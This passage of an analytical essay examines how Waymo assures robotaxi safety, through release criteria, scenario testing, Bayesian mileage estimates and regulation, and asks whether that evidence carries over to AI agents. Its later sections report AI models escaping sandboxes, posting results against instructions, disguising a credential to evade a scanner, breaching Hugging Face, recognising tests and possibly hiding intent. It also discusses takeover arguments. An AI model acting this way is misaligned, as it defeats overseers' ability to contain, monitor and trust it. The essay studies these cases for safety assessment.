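The approach depends on three stated assumptions, one of which is that engineers can identify a "sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards". The rare-novelty objection is that they can't. Favarò and colleagues don't claim that the list is ever finished, and they call the work of turning unknown hazards into known ones "discovery". But they describe their publication as a methods paper, and it doesn't include the safety case itself.

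Waymo's 2020 account of its methods described simulation, closed-course tests and road tests, but not the criteria for approving a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve such criteria. Waymo (2026) was still referring readers to these criteria in September.

Some of the twelve criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and closed serious problems on time. Others concern predicted performance: collisions per million miles at each level of severity, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and how often cars stop improperly or get stranded. The criterion for severe harm matters most for the novelty claim. It concerns how well the tests cover foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury. The suggested way to judge how many of these situations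 remain unknown is to use the rate at which engineers discover new ones.

A fall in the rate at which new kinds of hazard are discovered would distinguish a fleet with 100 kinds from one with 10,000. Waymo has published neither its rate nor the level it would accept. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) omits numerical targets for all twelve criteria, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. That is a fair reason not to propose a universal standard, but Waymo could still disclose its own.

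Each criterion has an owner who reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically overrides the others, so the Board weighs all twelve together. It also decides which driving conditions to allow, how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles it may drive and how to divide those miles between cities.

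The mileage cap helps against unforeseen hazards because it limits exposure to every hazard. Staged release helps less because the first stage can miss rare faults. If Waymo sent an update to 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, those cars would cover 200,000 miles in the first week. A fault that appears once every 50,000 miles would show up about four times, but one that appears once every 10 million miles would have only a 2% chance of showing up.

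The school bus fault got through this pre-release review three months after Waymo published the twelve criteria, one of which covers compliance with traffic rules. Monitoring caught the fault after release.

TÜV SÜD, the firm that audited Waymo's remote assistance, also audited the safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance. This is good evidence that Waymo handles claims and evidence as it describes. But the audit covered the process for building the safety argument, so it doesn't provide an independent judgement of whether a particular release is safe.

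### Tests of situations the fleet has not met

Waymo uses a large library of simulated scenarios to test how its system handles dangerous situations that other road users start. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers build the library from crash databases, dashcam footage, test driving and expert knowledge. Many scenarios start as staged events on a closed track, where the sensors record real vehicles and dummies. Engineers then change speeds and positions in simulation to make a collision more likely. Before each new driverless launch, they also run about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software, to check that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as happen there.

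Testing can prepare a car for a new city. Before launching in San Francisco, Waymo found that its test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, or jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

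To pass, the software must do at least as well as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in each group of scenarios, on both collisions and serious injuries. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger develops, and Waymo makes it shorter when the danger involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Unlike a real driver, the model can try braking, swerving left and swerving right in the same scenario, and Waymo counts the best result.

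That is a demanding standard, but the choice of scenarios limits what it can reveal. Engineers don't concentrate on situations that the model driver handles easily, because these don't help separate good performance from bad. Yet driving past a stopped school bus or into a coned-off lane is the sort of mistake an attentive person easily avoids. Kusano and colleagues leave failures that only a machine would make, and the search for "unknown-unknown" scenarios, to other methods such as hazard analysis and large-scale simulated driving.

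In a later version of the paper, Kusano (2026) reports that the library "converges to a representative set" for a given operating envelope. If so, new types of conflict are becoming rare, which is some evidence against a heavy tail. But the claim covers only conflicts that someone else starts, and neither version's summary gives a curve showing how quickly new types stopped appearing.

Real crashes are a better source of unfamiliar situations, because nobody at Waymo had to imagine them. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which produced 91 simulations.

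In 52 of these simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move began the conflict, and it avoided every collision. This was the easier test, because if a crash began with someone running a red light, any software that stops at red lights will pass. In the other 39, the software replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were rear-end collisions that it neither avoided nor made less severe.

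*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* compared the software with a model of an attentive driver in the 16 potentially avoidable responder cases that had become emergencies.

| | Waymo's software | Attentive model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The model's strong performance is more interesting, because it suggests that an alert, sober person could have prevented most of the harm. The software avoided 32 of the 39 responder collisions, but only 12 of those 32 needed emergency action. In the other 20, the car's ordinary driving seems to have been enough to avoid the collision.

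The comparison with the model driver leaves out the ordinary driving before each emergency, because the model starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash has the same omission.

Neither study can reveal a crash that only software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues add that police reports are a limited basis for reconstruction and that the software's real performance may vary. The crashes also cannot stay unfamiliar for long. Kusano and colleagues compared the Chandler reconstructions with their scenario library during their work, so later versions of the software may have been tested on similar cases.

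CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement of its newest tool, the World Model, a simulator that generates scenes instead of replaying them. It is meant to let the software practise complex scenarios long before it meets them on the road, and it should widen the range of tests a great deal. But the tests also need a way to identify bad outcomes. The simulator could easily produce the Sacramento street, with the badly parked pickup and the man waving a clipboard, and still count driving round the pickup as a success if the simulation left out the gas leak.

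### Adding prior confidence to the miles

This testing ought to reduce the number of miles a fleet must drive before anyone trusts it, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate by how much. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the method to driving, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

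Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is how probable someone considers each possible death rate before seeing the road data, and updates it as the miles accumulate. Few people can honestly specify a probability for every possible rate, and choosing a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions. The conservative method requires only a partial statement from an assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that this fleet meets its engineering goal." It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring answer.

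When there have been no deaths, that worst case is a 90% chance that the death rate exactly equals the goal and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit the fleet has to beat. A fleet that fails so narrowly is the hardest to tell from a good one.

Suppose the limit is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the goal is a rate 100 times lower, and we want 95% confidence that the fleet is within the limit. A prior of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((p − g)n), where p is the limit and g is the goal. The fleet must therefore drive 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation.

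| Prior confidence that the fleet meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the reduction in required road evidence comes from prior confidence. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no road evidence, so the case for release depends entirely on whatever justified that confidence.

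If the prior is too high, the method gives false reassurance. Suppose a company claims a prior of 90% when its evidence supports only 10%. After 69 million miles without a death, it would announce 95% confidence, but the justified figure would be 19%. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of passing this shorter test, compared with a 5% chance of passing RAND's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong prior could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. They would also look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. Robotaxis have hardly any such history. A stopping system also doesn't help when the car fails to recognise a danger, and a prior of 90% has to cover those situations too.

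If there is a single death, the same formula with the 90% prior requires far more driving, about 1.6 billion miles. This is because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a fleet meeting its goal is almost perfect, and one death is strong evidence against that possibility. Three deaths would raise the requirement to about 4.5 billion miles. Other drivers seem to have caused all three known deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymos, so an assessor would have to decide beforehand whether such deaths count.

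The method also applies to a new release. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full. With a 1% doubt, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, which would take Waymo five weeks at its early 2026 pace. With a 10% doubt, it needs about 117 million, which would take seven months, and by then Waymo would probably have changed the software again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version needs some road testing.

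I think this is the most honest way to combine the two kinds of evidence, mainly because an assessor has to state a prior that others can challenge, though Waymo hasn't published one.

### What standards and regulators accept as adequate

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use and environment. It doesn't prescribe a design or a testing method. It defines an acceptable result as one sufficient to achieve the overall risk set out in the safety case, so the developer largely chooses the level of risk. Assurance under UL 4600 is therefore adequate if the argument withstands criticism. A reviewer can raise the rare-novelty objection by challenging the claim that the list of hazards is complete, but only if the reviewer can see the argument.

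ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as with the car in Sacramento. It treats unknown hazardous situations as a separate problem. Under the standard, developers should cover the known situations and reduce the unknown ones. A system is adequate if its remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, with a measurable target to support the claim. For very rare harms, a target in miles would require too much driving to be practical, as RAND's calculation shows, so developers need indirect evidence, such as the rate at which they discover new hazardous situations.

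The United Nations has put similar ideas into regulation. Its vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the main text as Regulation 185. A parallel set of technical rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Regulation 185 won't govern Waymo's American service because the United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement.

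Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to persuade an authority that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and then keep reporting after approval. The reporting requirement implies that approval can't cover everything. The motoring federation FIA similarly described the rules, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

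In California, neither the DMV nor the Public Utilities Commission approves each software release, although the Commission reviews Waymo's passenger safety plan and any new type of vehicle. The evidence has often been the amount of driving and testing, as when Waymo cited 5 million road miles, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of tests in an early driverless application. The DMV's conditions for lifting the freeway ban are more specific, requiring Waymo to show that its cars can handle particular hazards. In practice, California treats a permit, a tolerable record and an answer to each known failure as adequate assurance.

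A low average risk isn't enough under any of these approaches. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal and ethical considerations to the technical ones, and Waymo's criteria cover particular behaviours as well as overall crash rates. But none of them requires proof that a car will handle situations nobody has foreseen. Instead, the developer is expected to keep looking for such situations and respond when one appears.

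Regulators could realistically ask for two more kinds of evidence. An outside body could write secret test scenarios and run each major release through them, which would show how the software handles situations its developers didn't choose. None of Waymo's twelve criteria includes such a test. Companies could also tell regulators how often they discover new kinds of failure and predict how many more the next 50 million miles will reveal. If a company repeatedly predicted two and found twenty, that would show it didn't understand the rare hazards its vehicles face, even if nobody had been hurt.

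## Whether the result carries over to other learned systems

Waymo's crash record is informative partly because driving has several features that make safety easy to measure. Whether similar conclusions hold for another learned system depends partly on whether it shares those features. The table applies seven conditions to two AI agents. The general-purpose agent is a language model that does software and office work for many users, with tools such as a web browser and a command line. The narrower agent answers a bank's customers.

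| Condition | Why it made the driving record informative | General-purpose agent | Bank's customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An envelope that people can state and enforce in physical terms | Everyone knows which conditions the miles cover | Fails | Holds, through software limits |
| A human benchmark for the same task | It gives the fleet's failure rate a comparison | Partly holds | Holds |
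| Frequent small failures that people can count | They make a rate measurable before a disaster happens | Partly holds | Holds |
| A limit on the harm of any one failure | A failure missing from the record can't outweigh everything in it | Fails | Partly holds |
| A safe stopping state | It offers a way out of situations that nobody foresaw | Partly holds | Holds |
| Failures that people notice quickly | The count is nearly complete, and repairs can come before many repeats | Partly holds | Partly holds |
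| The same behaviour whether or not anyone is measuring | Past conduct is a fair sample of future conduct | Fails | Probably holds |

Robotaxis don't fully meet all of these either. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and a fault in every car at once could do far more harm than a single crash.

### Boundaries that an agent can get around

A robotaxi's service area is geographic, so a car that leaves it is visibly out of bounds, while an AI agent's boundary is a set of software permissions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational envelope" for business agents that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold and the rules that govern its decisions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) would also include institutional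 rules. In its example, a robot could physically get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. Any safety guarantee lapses once the system leaves the envelope.

Such a boundary is harder to enforce than to write down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company was testing internally on a public programming challenge. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, when a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them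 later.

A Waymo left its operating envelope when a routing error sent it onto a freeway. Better driving software should make such errors rarer, but a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in its boundary.

A customer-service agent can have a much firmer boundary. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but can't use the internet or run arbitrary code. A bank's agent that has no tool for transferring money can't transfer any, even if it misunderstands a request.

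### Benchmarks and countable failures

Researchers can compare agents with people on how well they do a task, but they have much less data for comparing how often they cause harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The counterpart of an injury crash rate would be how often office workers delete the wrong files or leak data per thousand hours of work, but police don't record those mistakes as they do crashes.

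Other learned systems also have no obvious counterpart to the mile. Anthropic can't reliably group the requests it receives from other companies' software into sessions, so it counts individual uses of a tool. A coding job with 200 small edits therefore counts 200 times as much as a single email. A bank has an easier job because its human staff answer the same kinds of question from the same customers.

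The comparison is most promising for small failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to forecast a model's misbehaviour before release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. A second model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to see whether their forecasts were right.

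Most forecasts came within a factor of five of the actual rate. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method's worst miss was on a model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, compared with a forecast of 1.7.

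Outsiders can make forecasts of this kind from public chat logs, though the typical error was then a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.75. They have no similar substitute for a robotaxi company's unpublished mileage.

However, the main study left out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where much of the office and software work happens. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues made the simulation so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. The experiment shows that counting agents' failures is feasible, but it does not yet show how often agents fail for customers.

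The bank's agent is easier to test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, runs new versions through batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Tools that would alter real records return invented responses. The simulation catches faults such as failed tool calls, and the bank then decides whether to release a version based on what happens to real customers.

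### How much one failure can cost

A clean record limits expected losses only if there is a limit on what one failure can cost. Suppose a system has completed n tasks without a certain kind of failure, and that failure could cost at most H. By the 3/n bound, the expected loss is at most about 3H/n per task. After a million tasks without that failure, this limit is 3 cents per task if the worst case is $10,000, but $3,000 per task if the worst case is $1 billion.

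Developers of general-purpose agents plan for large-scale harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework covers single incidents in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In ordinary use, severe harm seems much less likely. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool uses and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, and its main example is sending an email to a customer. People seemed to be involved in 73% of the tool uses. These averages are reassuring about typical use, but they don't show how bad the worst case could be.

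A bank can set an operating envelope for its agent by capping the refunds it may issue to each customer. The bank also needs a limit on total refunds, in case the agent makes the same mistake with thousands of people.

### Stopping, and noticing that something is wrong

Stopping is often safer for an agent than for a car, which can block the road when it stops. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and a bank's agent can pass a customer to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

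Some actions can't be undone, however quickly the agent stops. OpenAI soon withdrew the results that its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cite them. This caused no harm, but a leaked password could spread the same way.

People usually notice a car crash immediately, but a wrong figure that an agent enters in a spreadsheet may go undetected for months. Even dramatic failures can go unnoticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that this was happening.

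OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it works as intended, OpenAI will catch some failures much faster than Waymo caught its school bus fault. But these rules cover only the company's own training, testing and internal use, so they don't apply when a customer uses a model, for example on a spreadsheet.

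A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee that errors will be found quickly either. A hospital could define the envelope of a skin cancer detector by camera, body part and patient, and compare the detector's results with those of doctors. But a missed cancer may go undiscovered for a long time. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives the example of a classifier that is more likely to miss cancers in patients with darker skin because it was trained on too few images of darker skin. A good average over all patients could hide this higher risk.

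### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

Waymo's crashes happen on public roads during real service, so the count doesn't depend on whether the software could recognise a test. Most safety evidence about general-purpose AI comes from tests, and models are good at recognising them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model on the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family scored highest. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

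It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard might both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model identified the situation as a simulated test in its reasoning and took the hazardous action anyway.

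*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting safety claims when a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in use. Another remedy is to make tests more like real use. In simulations built from real conversations, Williams and colleagues found signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use. The bank goes further by judging its agent on real customer outcomes, as Waymo does for its cars in its crash comparison.

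### The case for transfer

AI developers defend gradual release with much the same argument that supports Waymo's expansion. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that if AI improves continuously, developers can use each system to learn how to make the next one safer, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also listed autonomous vehicles among the fields whose layered defences it draws on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models."

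Supporters also expect the find-and-fix cycle to converge. "Bumpers", a proposal from Anthropic, describes developers repeatedly looking for warning signs, correcting the model and checking again, with more monitoring after release. It hypothesizes that this process is "fairly likely to converge, after a reasonably small number of iterations". As with cars, convergence depends on how many kinds of failure there are and how much each repair covers.

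The best evidence for this view is that some repairs seem to work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning much more often than Sol did, which led Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to doubt the value of its own tests. The improvement may be real, but a fall in the rate of such incidents during ordinary work would be stronger evidence.

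Others would borrow safety engineering's documentation as well as the cycle of repairs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues for learning from established safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers now use them for learned systems. A developer writing one would at least have to state which uses its evidence covers.

### The case against

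The objection to envelopes is that a general-purpose agent's tasks are too varied for anyone to list. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) accepts this for the model as a whole and calls evaluating such models without an envelope "intractable". Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify each aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. This suits a company that deploys an agent for one job, but it helps less when millions of people choose the jobs themselves. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which driverless fleets can estimate from their mileage.

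A good record may also reflect what a system couldn't yet do. Earlier OpenAI models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox. That would have looked like reliable compliance, but it didn't predict how a later model would behave, which kept trying for an hour. OpenAI argues that its gradual approach worked, because staff discovered the problem during limited internal use. They paused access, then restored it after writing new tests and adding monitoring. On 20 July 2026, the company said it had seen no serious circumvention since.

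The Hugging Face breach happened the same month. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had focused on internal use and its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The fix was too narrow, like Waymo's fixes for closed freeway lanes.

Human supervision can also make a system's safety record look better than it would without supervision. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Still, a record built while people approve every step is like miles driven with a safety driver on board, which researchers keep separate from Waymo's driverless miles.

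According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's argument put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. California's DMV has taken the opposite approach to freeways by requiring Waymo to prove that its cars can handle the hazards before they return.

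The most fundamental objection is that the worst failure might leave nobody able to make repairs. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that developers can safely test is in a different situation from one that could seize power. It compares this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a mock government in a small town. He might behave well there because the townspeople can still remove him. Robotaxi crashes don't create this problem, since regulators and other companies could learn even from the crash that led to Cruise's shutdown.

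Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, replies in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that there would be many stages between the small town and the dictatorship. Each generation of models would take on larger jobs, and a tendency to deceive would cause visible and growing failures well before a catastrophe. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also points out that people can still learn from failures that don't cause extinction.

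One commenter replied to Barak with a scenario in which those failures stop being visible. Suppose models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, but can't seize power until they reach a much higher level. Researchers could then study deceptive models only while they were still bad at deception, and the number of observed failures might fall just as the danger grew. Barak thinks models are unlikely to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

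Fleet records can't settle this dispute, because a robotaxi wouldn't drive well now in order to crash later. They do support Barak's narrower point that engineers learn a great deal from frequent, visible failures. Another commenter suggested a test based on this, in which developers would have to get current models close to zero failures on the safety problems they say they can control before building more powerful ones. Failing that test would be strong evidence against the find-and-fix cycle, but passing it would be much weaker evidence for the cycle if the models could tell that their failures were being counted.
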